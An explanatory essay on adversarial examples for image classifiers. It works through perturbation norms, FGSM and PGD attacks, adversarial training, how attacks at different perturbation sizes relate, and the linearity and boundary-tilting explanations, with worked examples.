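# Adversarial examples across perturbation sizes and the linearity explanation

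## Adversarial examples and what inclusion between perturbation sizes means

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The standard case is an image that a network labels correctly until someone adds a faint pattern that a person would hardly notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered a handful of assorted images until AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, classified every one as an ostrich. The alterations averaged about 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Random noise does far less harm. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, deliberate alterations of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise about sixteen times as strong left about half the digits correctly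 classified.

Every attack of this kind works under a limit on how far it may move the input, and a defender who trains a network to resist attacks has to pick a limit to train against. The defender therefore needs to know how attacks under one limit relate to attacks under another. Saying that small perturbation sizes are included in large ones can mean at least five different things. Two of these claims are true by definition, but the other three depend on how the trained network behaves and can be false.

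### Scores, margins and sizes

A classifier takes in a list of numbers x (for an image, its pixel values), computes one score per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. To check whether an input is safe, Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, subtract a rival class's score from the correct class's score and ask how low an attacker can push the difference. When the rival is the strongest one, this difference is called the margin. The prediction is correct if the margin is positive and wrong if it is negative, so the attacker tries to push it below zero.

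Training reduces a related number, the loss, which is large when the network scores the correct class low compared with the others. The loss gradient used in attacks has one number per pixel, which measures how fast the loss rises as that pixel's value increases slightly. Anyone with a copy of the network can compute it quickly.

A norm measures the size of a perturbation δ. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so a perturbation that changes every pixel by 0.3 has an ℓ∞ size of 0.3 but an ℓ2 size of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4. A perturbation size ε, the largest change an attacker may make, therefore means little without the norm and the pixel scale.

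Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used the ℓ∞ norm with ε = 0.3 on MNIST and ε = 8 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Many later papers use the same values. The CIFAR-10 value is for pixels scaled from 0 to 255. On a scale of 0 to 1, it is 8/255, or about 0.031, roughly a tenth of the MNIST value. A larger ε is workable on MNIST because its pixels are nearly all black or white, and people can read the digits through a good deal of grey. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, so no classifier could tell the original images apart.

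Zhang and Evans acknowledge that these norms do not match human vision. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call the norm-based set-up highly limited, but they keep it because it is precise and because a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones. They define x′ as a valid adversarial example for x if the classifier gets x′ wrong and the distance between x and x′ is at most ε.

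One can also ask how small a perturbation is enough to change the prediction for a given input. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) uses the shortest vector, in ℓ2 length, that carries the image across the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls the length of the shortest such vector, in any chosen norm, the local robust radius. When the clean prediction is correct, a plainer name for this radius is "threshold size", the smallest perturbation size at which the input flips to a wrong class. This is the threshold over all directions. The threshold along a single fixed direction is the distance at which the margin first turns negative, and it can be much larger.

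### Attacks, adversarial training and robust accuracy

Finding the worst allowed perturbation exactly is usually out of reach for a deep network, so attacks approximate it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the cheapest useful one, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Compute the loss gradient once, at the clean input. Keep only the sign of each entry. Then move every pixel by ε according to its sign:

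x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here L is the loss, θ the network's weights and y the correct class. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, this single step made a maxout network (a network whose units are piecewise linear) misclassify 89.4% of the test digits, and a plain softmax classifier, with no hidden layers, misclassify 99.9%. The gradient does not depend on ε, so FGSM always moves a given input in the same direction, and ε sets only the distance. The step has ℓ∞ size exactly ε because every pixel with a non-zero gradient changes by the full ε.

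Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps. At each one it recomputes the gradient at the current point, moves every pixel by a small amount α according to the sign, and then clips the result back into the allowed set around the original input:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The symbol Π stands for the clipping. Mądry and colleagues ran 40 steps of 0.01 against their MNIST network, starting from a random point within ε = 0.3, and trained their CIFAR-10 network with 7 steps of size 2 inside a limit of 8. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, so it can change direction and may finish anywhere inside the allowed set.

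Adversarial training feeds such attacked inputs back into training. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, the outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed images, and E averages over the data. In practice, each training step runs PGD on the current batch and then updates the weights on the perturbed images. An MNIST network trained this way classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly, 95.6% under FGSM and 89.3% under the heaviest PGD attack tested (100 steps, restarted 20 times). For CIFAR-10 the figures were 87.3%, 56.1% and 45.8%. These results are from 2017, so they illustrate the pattern but not the current state of defences.

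The last two numbers in each series are robust accuracies, the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack at a stated perturbation size. They differ because the attacks differ in strength. The true robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. A measured figure can overestimate this share but not underestimate it, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist.

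The overestimate can be very large. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) describes gradient masking as a defence that makes the gradient useless to the attacker because it is too small, too noisy, or points the wrong way. Carlini and colleagues stress that the adversarial perturbations may all still exist, and that an attacker may find them by estimating gradients from queries to the model or by switching to another loss function. Training against FGSM alone can cause gradient masking even if the defender doesn't intend it, which is one reason they warn against using FGSM as the only test.

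### Pockets or directions

The two earliest explanations of adversarial examples disagree about how they are distributed in input space. Szegedy and colleagues described them as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits but optimisation can find. Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (2021), in *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks*, recount the comparison used for this hypothesis: there is a rational number next to every real number, yet the chance of drawing one at random is zero. Goodfellow and colleagues instead proposed the linearity hypothesis, that networks respond almost linearly to changes in the input. On this account, a linear response is enough to produce adversarial examples in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, because many tiny changes, one per pixel, each shift the score in the same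 harmful direction and add up. If this is right, adversarial examples fill broad regions, and, as Goodfellow and colleagues put it, "The direction of perturbation, rather than the specific point in space, matters most."

*Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey, reports that no explanation has won general acceptance. It also reports that Gu and Rigazio measured the pockets and found them fairly large and locally continuous, not scattered like the rational numbers. Barati and colleagues add that the pocket explanation does not explain why a classifier would behave that way. There is also evidence against the linearity explanation. In *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), Tanay and Griffin enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and found that linear classifiers became no easier to fool, which is hard to reconcile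 with an explanation based on dimension. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later challenged the premise that networks are nearly linear.

The pocket and linear explanations differ on what happens when an attacker enlarges a perturbation that works. If adversarial examples lie in fine pockets, the larger perturbation moves the input out of the pocket, and the network is probably right again. Under the linear explanation, the larger perturbation works even better.

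### Five relations between a small size and a large one

For a given norm and two perturbation sizes, such as 0.1 and 0.3, "the small size is included in the large one" could mean any of the following.

1. Nesting: every adversarial example within the small size is also within the large one.
2. Persistence: an input that an attacker can spoil at the small size, an attacker can also spoil at the large size.
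3. Scaling up: a successful perturbation stays successful when one multiplies it by a number above 1.
4. Shared direction: the most damaging direction is the same at both sizes.
5. Transfer of training: training at one size protects at the other.

Zhang and Evans define the set of adversarial examples for an input as all points within distance ε of it that the classifier gets wrong. Only the distance condition depends on ε, and any point within 0.1 of the input is also within 0.3, so the set for ε = 0.1 is nested inside the set for ε = 0.3. The reverse does not follow, because an adversarial example at distance 0.25 belongs only to the larger set. The definition does not guarantee that a closer one exists.

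An input is robust at ε exactly when its set of adversarial examples at that size is empty. The set at 0.3 contains the set at 0.1, so an input that is not robust at 0.1 is not robust at 0.3 either. True robust accuracy at ε is the share of inputs whose threshold size over all directions is above ε. As ε increases, inputs can leave that share but cannot return, so for any classifier, true robust accuracy can fall or stay level but cannot rise.

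Evaluators use this to test their attacks. Carlini and colleagues ask them to verify that a larger perturbation budget gives a strictly higher success rate, and to extend the range until the attack succeeds every time. Logic guarantees only that the success rate won't fall, but it can be expected to rise as long as some inputs have thresholds between the two budgets. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) reports results that appear to pass this test. Under 40-step PGD, the defended model's accuracy was 44.83% at ε = 8/255, 26.59% at 16/255, 14.66% at 32/255 and 8.12% at 64/255, and an effectively unlimited attack reduced it to zero. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) reports the same steady decline to zero under 7-step PGD on CIFAR-10 and the related dataset CIFAR-100.

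A model's true accuracy under attack cannot rise as the perturbation budget grows, because every perturbation allowed at a smaller budget is also allowed at a larger one. If the measured accuracy rises, the attack must have missed perturbations that fool the model. For this reason, *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists a success rate that does not grow with the allowed distortion as a symptom of gradient masking, along with one-step attacks that beat iterative ones and gradient-free attacks that beat gradient-based ones.

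When robust accuracy under an attack of size at most ε falls as ε grows, the attack has passed a sanity check, but the fall does not support the linearity hypothesis. A perfectly linear classifier would show it, but so would a network riddled with isolated pockets of adversarial examples, because a wider search takes in more pockets.

### Scaling up and star-shaped regions

Scaling up is the first of the five relations that can be false. *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (Luo, Boix and colleagues, 2015) states it as a consequence of linearity. If the network's response to a perturbation is a weighted sum of the pixel changes, then multiplying the perturbation by a constant c above 1 multiplies the response by c, so a perturbation large enough to change the classification still changes it after scaling. For classifiers in general, the exact condition for the relation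 to hold is geometric.

Let x be an input that the classifier labels correctly, and let C be the set of all points the classifier assigns to the same class as x. C is star-shaped around x if, for every point z in C, the line segment from x to z lies entirely in C. Scaling up holds for every perturbation of x exactly when C is star-shaped around x.

If scaling up fails, there is a perturbation δ and a number c > 1 such that x + δ is wrong but x + cδ is correct. The point x + δ lies on the segment from x to x + cδ, so C is not star-shaped. Conversely, if C is not star-shaped, then for some correct point z there is a wrong point x + t(z − x) on the segment from x to z. Both ends of the segment are correct, so 0 < t < 1. Let δ = t(z − x) and c = 1/t. Then c > 1, x + δ is wrong, and x + cδ = z is correct, so scaling up fails.

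(Images add a small complication, since pixel values have to stay between 0 and 1. The statement survives if one considers only multiples that remain valid images. Clipping an oversized perturbation back into range is another matter, because it changes the direction.)

Being star-shaped is a weaker condition than being convex. A five-pointed star meets it because a straight line from the centre to any point of the star stays inside, but the star is not convex because a line between the tips of neighbouring arms goes outside. Linear classifiers have convex regions, so they meet the condition. The condition rules out any direction along which the classifier goes from right to wrong and back to right. Each direction then has a single threshold, with the classifier correct before it and wrong beyond it, and these thresholds together describe the complete set of adversarial perturbations. That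 would be the literal sense in which a perturbation's direction matters rather than its exact size.

Here is a classifier for which it fails. Look along one ray from x, with t as the distance travelled, and let the margin be

m(t) = 1 − 10t + 20 · max(0, t − 0.15)

The margin starts at 1, falls to zero at t = 0.1 and to its minimum of −0.5 at t = 0.15, then rises through zero at t = 0.2 and stays positive. So the classifier is right up to 0.1, wrong between 0.1 and 0.2, and right again beyond 0.2. A single rectified linear unit (the "max" in the formula, and the most common building block of modern networks) is enough to produce this. If the input is one number, the only other direction is negative t, where the formula gives a margin above 1 and the classifier is always right.

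The perturbation t = 0.15 succeeds, but doubling it to 0.3 returns the margin to its starting value of 1, so scaling up is false for this input. Persistence still holds, because an attacker with a larger budget can still choose to move by only 0.15. The input therefore remains vulnerable at any budget above 0.1.

The example also shows that adversarial regions can be broad, contrary to the pocket hypothesis, without extending indefinitely. Goodfellow and colleagues varied ε along the FGSM direction and argued that adversarial examples occupy contiguous stretches of that line, not fine pockets. The stretch from 0.1 to 0.2 is contiguous, but it ends at 0.2. Evidence that the regions are broad therefore doesn't guarantee that a perturbation will still work when scaled up, because that would require the regions to extend indefinitely.

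### Exactly ε or at most ε

An attack that must use its whole perturbation budget can miss adversarial examples that an attack free to use any part of it could find. In the example, FGSM succeeds at ε = 0.15 but lands on a correctly classified point at ε = 0.3, so an evaluation with FGSM alone would record the model as fooled at the smaller size but not at the larger one. The gradient at the clean input points in the right direction, but the step overshoots. PGD would avoid this error because the gradient reverses past 0.15, so small steps turn back towards the point of greatest loss. A fix that takes less computation than PGD is to try a range of step lengths from zero up to ε in the FGSM direction and count the model as fooled if any of them works.

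A rise in accuracy with ε can therefore mean two things. If the attack is supposed to search thoroughly among perturbations of size at most ε, the rise means that the attack is defective. If the attack uses only perturbations of size exactly ε, the rise may mean only that scaling up a perturbation stops it from working on some inputs. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* also plots the loss under FGSM against ers ε, and takes a straight upward line as a sign that the gradients are not masked. That inference is reasonable, but a line that bends does not show that they are masked, since the line in the example bends at 0.15 without any masking.

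One advantage of exact-size attacks is that their accuracy curves carry information about linearity. Luo and colleagues took fixed perturbations, varied only their length, and found that accuracy fell on average as the length grew. No definition guarantees that result, so it counts in favour of scaling up. But an average doesn't show what happened to each image. If 40 of 100 images are misclassified at one length and 70 at twice that length, all 40 may have stayed misclassified while 30 more joined them, or 10 of the 40 may have recovered while 40 new ones failed. The curve is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires a record of each image's result at each length.

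### Directions and training

Shared direction means that the worst perturbations at different sizes, the ones that reduce the margin most, point in the same direction. For example, the worst perturbation within 0.1 and the worst within 0.3 share a direction if they are equal once each is divided by its length. This holds for a linear classifier. In general, simple cases show that neither shared direction nor scaling up implies the other.

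Scaling up fails for the one-unit classifier above, but its worst direction stays the same. Positive t is the harmful direction at every budget, and beyond 0.15 the attacker leaves the extra budget unused. The opposite can also happen. Suppose an attacker can choose between two directions, A and B. Along A, the margin drops to −0.5 at a distance of 0.15 and then stays flat. Along B, the margin doesn't change until 0.2, then falls to −5 by 0.3 and stays there. Each ray crosses from right to wrong once and never returns, so scaling up holds on both. Yet the best attack within 0.15 uses A and the best attack within 0.3 uses B. Evidence that old attacks keep working at larger sizes is therefore not evidence that they remain the best attacks, and a defender who has blocked the worst direction at one size may find that a different direction is worst at another. Mądry and colleagues give some reason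 to take this possibility seriously, because the perturbations they found lined up less well with the gradient as the allowed scale grew.

FGSM alone cannot settle the matter. Its formula gives the same direction for every perturbation size, so agreement between its small and large perturbations is not evidence about the network.

Defenders care most about whether training at one perturbation size protects a network at another, larger or smaller. Some protection at smaller sizes follows from inclusion. For any fixed set of weights, the worst loss within 0.1 cannot exceed the worst loss within 0.3, because every perturbation within 0.1 is also within 0.3. Training at 0.3 therefore lowers an upper bound on the worst loss at 0.1, and a network that withstands every perturbation up to 0.3 also withstands every perturbation up to 0.1.

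Adversarial training at one perturbation size does not guarantee robustness at smaller sizes, because training includes only the perturbations that its attack produces. If the attack always takes full-size steps, the network can learn to resist those while remaining vulnerable to shorter ones. This happens in FGSM training as part of catastrophic overfitting. Also, the worst-case error at a larger size is only an upper bound on the error at smaller sizes, so reducing it does not necessarily reduce the error at those sizes. Clean images, which have a perturbation size of zero, are the extreme case. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% accuracy on clean images after ordinary training, but 87.3% after adversarial training at 8/255.

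The definitions don't guarantee that a network trained at a small perturbation size will be robust at a larger one. A network's robust accuracy at 0.3 can't exceed its robust accuracy at 0.1, but it can be as low as zero. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network at 0.3 and tested it against PGD attacks of other sizes. Its accuracy held up at every size below 0.3 and dropped sharply a little above 0.3.

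## Linear classifiers: one attack direction for every size

For a linear classifier with two classes, scaling up and shared direction can both be proved in a few lines of algebra, which also give each input's threshold size. Both results weaken when there are more than two classes or pixel values are bounded, and neither explains why the threshold sizes are so small.

### The worst perturbation for two classes

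Let the score be w·x + b. Here w holds one weight per pixel, w·x is the sum of every pixel value times its weight, and b is a constant. The classifier predicts class +1 if the score is positive and class −1 if it is negative. With y as the correct label, +1 or −1, the margin is

m = y(w·x + b)

which agrees with the earlier definition if class −1 has a fixed score of zero.

Now add a perturbation δ. The margin becomes m + y(w·δ), and the added term is a sum with one contribution per pixel, y·wᵢ·δᵢ. No pixel's contribution depends on any other pixel, so the attacker can minimise them one at a time. If each pixel may move by at most ε, the lowest possible contribution is −ε|wᵢ|, and the attacker gets it by moving the pixel the full distance against the sign of y·wᵢ. Adding up all the pixels gives

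worst perturbation: δ = −ε y sign(w)

worst margin: m − ε‖w‖₁

threshold size: m / ‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights.

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓₚ and Gaussian noise*, reach the same threshold geometrically, by growing a cube around the input until one of its corners touches the decision boundary, and also derive thresholds for other norms. In the ℓ2 norm, the threshold is m/‖w‖₂, and the worst perturbation points straight at the boundary, along −y·w. In the ℓ1 norm, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, the threshold is m divided by the largest absolute weight, and the worst perturbation changes only the pixel with that weight. The worst direction therefore depends on the norm, but within a norm all perturbation sizes share the same worst direction, because ε enters only as a multiplier.

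If a perturbation δ makes a linear classifier misclassify an input, every larger multiple of δ does too, even when δ is far from the worst-case perturbation. Multiplying δ by t gives a margin of m + t·y(w·δ), which is linear in t. This margin is positive at t = 0, so once it becomes negative it stays negative as t grows.

If pixel values had no limits, almost any direction or its reverse would also be adversarial at some size. Unless w·δ is exactly zero, either δ or −δ lowers the margin, and a long enough step that way crosses the boundary. Directions differ only in how long the step has to be. Goodfellow and colleagues claim something similar for neural networks, that a direction only needs a positive dot product with the loss gradient and ε only needs to be large enough. For a two-class linear classifier, this is exactly true. The worst direction depends on the input only through its label,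 so a single pattern makes the classifier mislabel every image of a class, each from its own threshold size onwards.

FGSM, the one-step attack along the sign of the loss gradient, finds this worst perturbation exactly. The loss of logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, rises as the margin falls, so the sign of its gradient is −y sign(w). Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM to attack a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. At ε = 0.25, the attack raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

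### An example with 784 inputs

Suppose an image has 784 pixels, like an MNIST digit, every weight is 0.02 or −0.02, and the margin is 1.568. Then ‖w‖₁ = 784 × 0.02 = 15.68, and the threshold size is 1.568/15.68 = 0.1.

At ε = 0.05 the worst margin is 1.568 − 0.784 = 0.784, so the classifier is right under every allowed perturbation. At ε = 0.2 the worst margin is 1.568 − 3.136 = −1.568, so the perturbed input is as far on the wrong side of the decision boundary as the original was on the right side. The worst perturbation at 0.2 is the one at 0.05 with every entry multiplied by four.

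Random noise of the same size usually shifts the score far less than the attack does. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel is raised or lowered by 0.1, each pixel shifts the score by 0.002 in a random direction, and most of the shifts cancel. The total shift has a standard deviation of 0.002 × √784 = 0.056, which is 1/28 of the margin. The noise would bring the margin down to zero only if all 784 pixels changed in the harmful direction, and the chance of that is about 1 in 10²³⁶. The attack at the threshold size also changes every pixel by 0.1 and differs from the noise only in the signs of the changes.

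### Harmful changes add up, random ones cancel

Goodfellow and colleagues base their dimension argument on this arithmetic. They note that an 8-bit image discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the pixel range, so a sensible classifier should not react to changes that small. But the score can move by ε times the number of inputs times the average absolute weight. This effect grows in proportion to the number of inputs, even though the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε.

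To see the scale of this, keep the weights at 0.02 and the margin at 1.568, and enlarge the input to 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers. Changing each by 1/255 can now move the score by 11.8, more than seven times the margin. Random changes of 1/255 would typically move it by about 0.03. (Holding the margin fixed while the image grows is a big assumption, and the main objection to the argument goes after it.)

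The effect of random noise grows only with the square root of the number of inputs, so the gap between noise and attack widens as the number of inputs grows. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved a version of this for all linear classifiers. They compared the ℓ2 length of the shortest perturbation that changes the prediction with the length at which a random perturbation has a given small probability of changing it. For a probability of 1%, they proved that the random length is between about 0.31√d and 1.07√d times the adversarial length, where d is the number of inputs. With 784 inputs, that is roughly 9 to 30 times. They also measured both lengths on a linear classifier that separated MNIST 4s from 5s, with images scaled to length 1. The average adversarial length was 0.08 and the average random length was 0.97, a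 ratio of about 12. Two nonlinear (polynomial) classifiers needed longer perturbations of both kinds, but the ratios were similar, at 11 and 10.

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) studies an intermediate case, in which the attacker chooses the worst perturbation within a randomly drawn subspace of m dimensions. This perturbation must be about √(d/m) times as long as the unrestricted worst-case one. An attacker who controls a random 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only about ten times as long, which may still be too small for a person to notice.

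Having many inputs doesn't guarantee a gap, however. For noise and attacks measured in ℓ∞, Franceschi and colleagues show that the ratio is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, up to constants. In the example this is 15.68/0.56 = 28. If the classifier puts all its weight on one pixel, the ratio is 1, and random noise does about as well as an attack, even in an image with a million pixels. A large gap requires the weights to be spread over many inputs. Randomly drawn weights are spread this way, and their ratio grows in proportion to √d.

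Franceschi and colleagues also used their theory to predict how coarsely pixel values can be rounded before a classifier changes its answer, since rounding errors behave much like random noise. The deep network VGG-19 kept its label for most photographs from the ImageNet collection when pixel values were rounded to as few as 3 bits. By contrast, Goodfellow and colleagues made another deep network, GoogLeNet, misclassify an ImageNet photograph with changes the size of the last bit of an 8-bit image.

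Training on random noise gives little protection against FGSM, for the same reason that random noise makes a poor attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained MNIST networks on images with random noise added to every pixel. FGSM still produced error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, depending on the type of noise, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

### Networks that withstand noise larger than the attacks

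In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested how large random noise can get before it changes a prediction as a small attack does. They split CIFAR-10 into two-class problems, one for each pair of classes, and trained a separate convolutional network on each. For every image, they looked for a successful attack with a gradient-based method and recorded its ℓ2 length. They then drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was 2, 5 or 10 times that length, and noted whether any of them changed the prediction. They did the same for Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and for German traffic signs. For ImageNet, they used two ready-made networks with 1,000 classes and reported only the largest radius.

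| Test images | Inputs | Open to attack | Flipped by noise, 2× | 5× | 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97.07% | – | – | 1.4% |

The noise columns give the share of images open to attack for which at least one of 2,000 random draws succeeded. On ImageNet, which has by far the most input dimensions, noise ten times as long as the attack almost never works. This fits the √d rule, which would put the typical ratio of noise length to attack length in the hundreds for ImageNet and at about 55 for CIFAR-10.

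Sutton and colleagues also prove a bound for a single input at distance ε from a flat boundary. A perturbation drawn at random from a ball of radius r around an input of n numbers crosses the boundary with probability at most ½(1 − ε²/r²)^(n/2), which falls exponentially as n grows. The bound looks too optimistic when compared with their own CIFAR-10 results. For noise ten times the length of the attack and an input of 3,072 numbers, the bound is about 1 in 10 million per draw, so 2,000 draws should almost never succeed, yet they succeeded on 40.57% of the images. One possible reason is that the boundaries curve. Another is that the attack missed the shortest perturbation. The bound is very sensitive to that length, and would be consistent with about four successes in 2,000 draws if the shortest perturbation were 60% as long as the one found. So the experiment supports the broad claim that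 attacks are far more efficient than noise, but it doesn't establish that the boundaries are flat.

Sutton and colleagues caution that the ℓ2 length of noise with a fixed ℓ∞ size grows in proportion to √n, where n is the number of inputs. The exponential decline they describe is for noise of fixed ℓ2 length, so it doesn't automatically apply to noise of, say, 0.1 per pixel.

### Several classes, and pixels with limits

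With more than two classes, a linear classifier computes one weighted sum per class, and the input has a separate margin against each rival class. Each margin is linear, so the two-class algebra applies to each rival separately. The classifier is right where all the margins are positive. This region is convex, so if a perturbation causes an error on an input that was classified correctly, scaling the perturbation up still causes an error.

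With more than one rival class, the best attack direction can change with ε. Suppose there are two rivals, and an attack of size ε can lower the first margin to 1 − 5ε at most, or the second to 3 − 10ε. The first margin reaches zero at ε = 0.2 and the second at ε = 0.3. They are equal at ε = 0.4, where both are −1. The attacker does the most damage by pushing towards the first rival below 0.4 and towards the second above it. At ε = 0.5, for instance, the margins are −1.5 and −2. The two directions may have little in common, because each depends on the signs of a different set of weight differences.

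The attack towards the first rival still works at every size above 0.2, so the switch doesn't change the input's threshold size. As ε grows, the attacker switches only to a rival whose margin falls faster, so with ten classes, and therefore nine rivals, the worst direction changes at most eight times.

FGSM doesn't account for these switches. For a softmax classifier, the usual linear model for several classes, the loss gradient at the clean input is an average of the directions towards the rivals, weighted towards those with higher predicted probability. The sign of that average may not be the best direction towards any one of them. Goodfellow and colleagues remark that a single perturbation usually can't line up with the weight vectors of all the classes. So FGSM is exact for two classes, but with more classes it can be suboptimal even on a linear model.

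Pixel limits cause a different problem, because clipping a scaled-up perturbation changes its direction. Most MNIST pixels are already at 0 or 1 and often can't move in the harmful direction, and others reach a limit partway. The worst perturbation still works when scaled up and clipped, because every pixel that still moves lowers the margin. Other perturbations can stop working. Suppose the margin is 0.04 and a perturbation raises two pixels by 0.1 each. Raising the first pixel lowers the margin by 1 per unit, but the pixel is at 0.9 and can rise by only 0.1. Raising the second increases the margin by 0.5 per unit, and it has plenty of room. The new margin is 0.04 − 0.1 + 0.05 = −0.01, so the classifier is wrong. Doubling the perturbation and clipping it raises the first pixel by 0.1 and the second by 0.2. The margin is then 0.04 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.04, so the classifier is correct again.

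### Does dimension make attacks easier?

Tanay and Griffin (2016) object that the dimension argument counts the growth in the change in score but not the growth in the score itself. If an image has more pixels and the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, both grow in proportion to the number of pixels. In the worked example, going from 784 pixels to 40,000 raises ‖w‖₁ from 15.68 to 800 and the margin from 1.568 to 80, so the threshold size is still 0.1.

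Their test with enlarged MNIST digits used 3s and 7s at 28 × 28 and 200 × 200 pixels, with a little random noise added at both sizes. A linear classifier had a 2.7% error rate at either size. To make it misclassify 99% of the test digits, they needed perturbations of ℓ2 length 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. The large images have 51 times as many pixels, so the root-mean-square change per pixel was about the same, 0.164 on the small images and 0.155 on the large ones.

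I would not read this as showing that dimension never matters. An enlarged digit contains no new information, since each new pixel is an interpolation of its neighbours plus a bit of noise. In a toy problem from Fawzi and colleagues, a linear classifier does become easier to attack in ℓ∞ as the images grow. Images of one class contain a vertical line and are slightly brighter, while images of the other contain a horizontal line and are slightly darker. No linear classifier can tell the lines apart by orientation, so it has to use the brightness. Fawzi and colleagues set the brightness shift at 0.1/√d, which keeps the ℓ2 threshold of their linear classifier at 0.1 for every image size. The ℓ∞ threshold equals the brightness shift, so it shrinks as the images grow, down to 0.002 at 2,500 pixels. By the formula m/‖w‖₁, extra inputs help an ℓ∞ attacker when the margin m grows more slowly than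 ‖w‖₁, and Tanay and Griffin chose a case where the two grow together.

Their second counterexample, which is harder to dispute, uses two classes of 100 × 100 images. In both, the left half is random noise. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class learns to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. To change its answer, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, and going further produces a genuine image of the other class. Each image has 10,000 pixels and the classifier is linear, yet there is nothing one would want to call an adversarial example. So linearity and many dimensions are not sufficient to produce adversarial examples.

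### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin argue that adversarial examples also require the decision boundary to lie close to the data. Real images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A classifier can tilt its boundary along a direction in which the data barely vary and lose almost no accuracy, but the tilted boundary may run very near the images.

For example, a linear classifier with two inputs might separate one class at (1, 0) from another at (−1, 0), so that the second input is always zero. The weights (1, 0) and (1, 10) give identical scores on all the data, with a margin of 1 everywhere. But the ℓ2 threshold is 1 for the first set of weights and 1/√101, or about 0.1, for the second. In ℓ∞ the thresholds are 1 and 1/11. The second classifier's thresholds are lower because it has a large weight on an input that never varies in the data but that an attacker can change.

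Tanay and Griffin measured the tilt as the angle between the classifier's weight vector and the line joining the average images of the two classes. They calculated that if the variance in one direction is a millionth of that in the other, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the predictions. They then trained linear classifiers on the 3s and 7s with seven strengths of regularisation, the penalty that discourages large weights. The angle was about 4° with the strongest penalty and about 83° with the weakest, and accuracy on new digits was best at intermediate strengths. With weak regularisation, the classifiers overfitted, and the perturbations that fooled them became small and noise-like, much like those that fool deep networks. With strong regularisation, the perturbations were plainly visible and looked like an average 3 minus an average 7. The most extreme case was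 a classifier built after a preprocessing step that rescales every direction to equal variance. Its test error was only 1.5%, yet a perturbation of around 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to change its answer.

They also suggest that overfitting causes a non-linear version of the same tilting in deep networks. This hypothesis is based on how similar the perturbations look, and their experiments on tilting use only linear classifiers.

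The objection weakens the linear account as an explanation of why adversarial examples exist and why they are so small. A high-dimensional linear classifier may have tiny or enormous threshold sizes, depending on how its weights relate to the data, and linearity doesn't predict which. When the weights are spread over many inputs, the dimension argument still explains why random noise is so much weaker than an attack. The objection doesn't affect the results on perturbation size, because a tilted boundary is still flat. For two classes, the threshold is still m/‖w‖₁, the worst direction is still the same at every size, and a successful perturbation still succeeds when an attacker scales it up. Tilting lowers the threshold by making ‖w‖₁ large compared with the margin.

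## Do neural networks respond linearly along an attack direction?

A perturbation that fools a linear classifier keeps working when an attacker scales it up, because the margin falls linearly with the perturbation's size. The same holds for a neural network to the extent that its margin falls nearly linearly.

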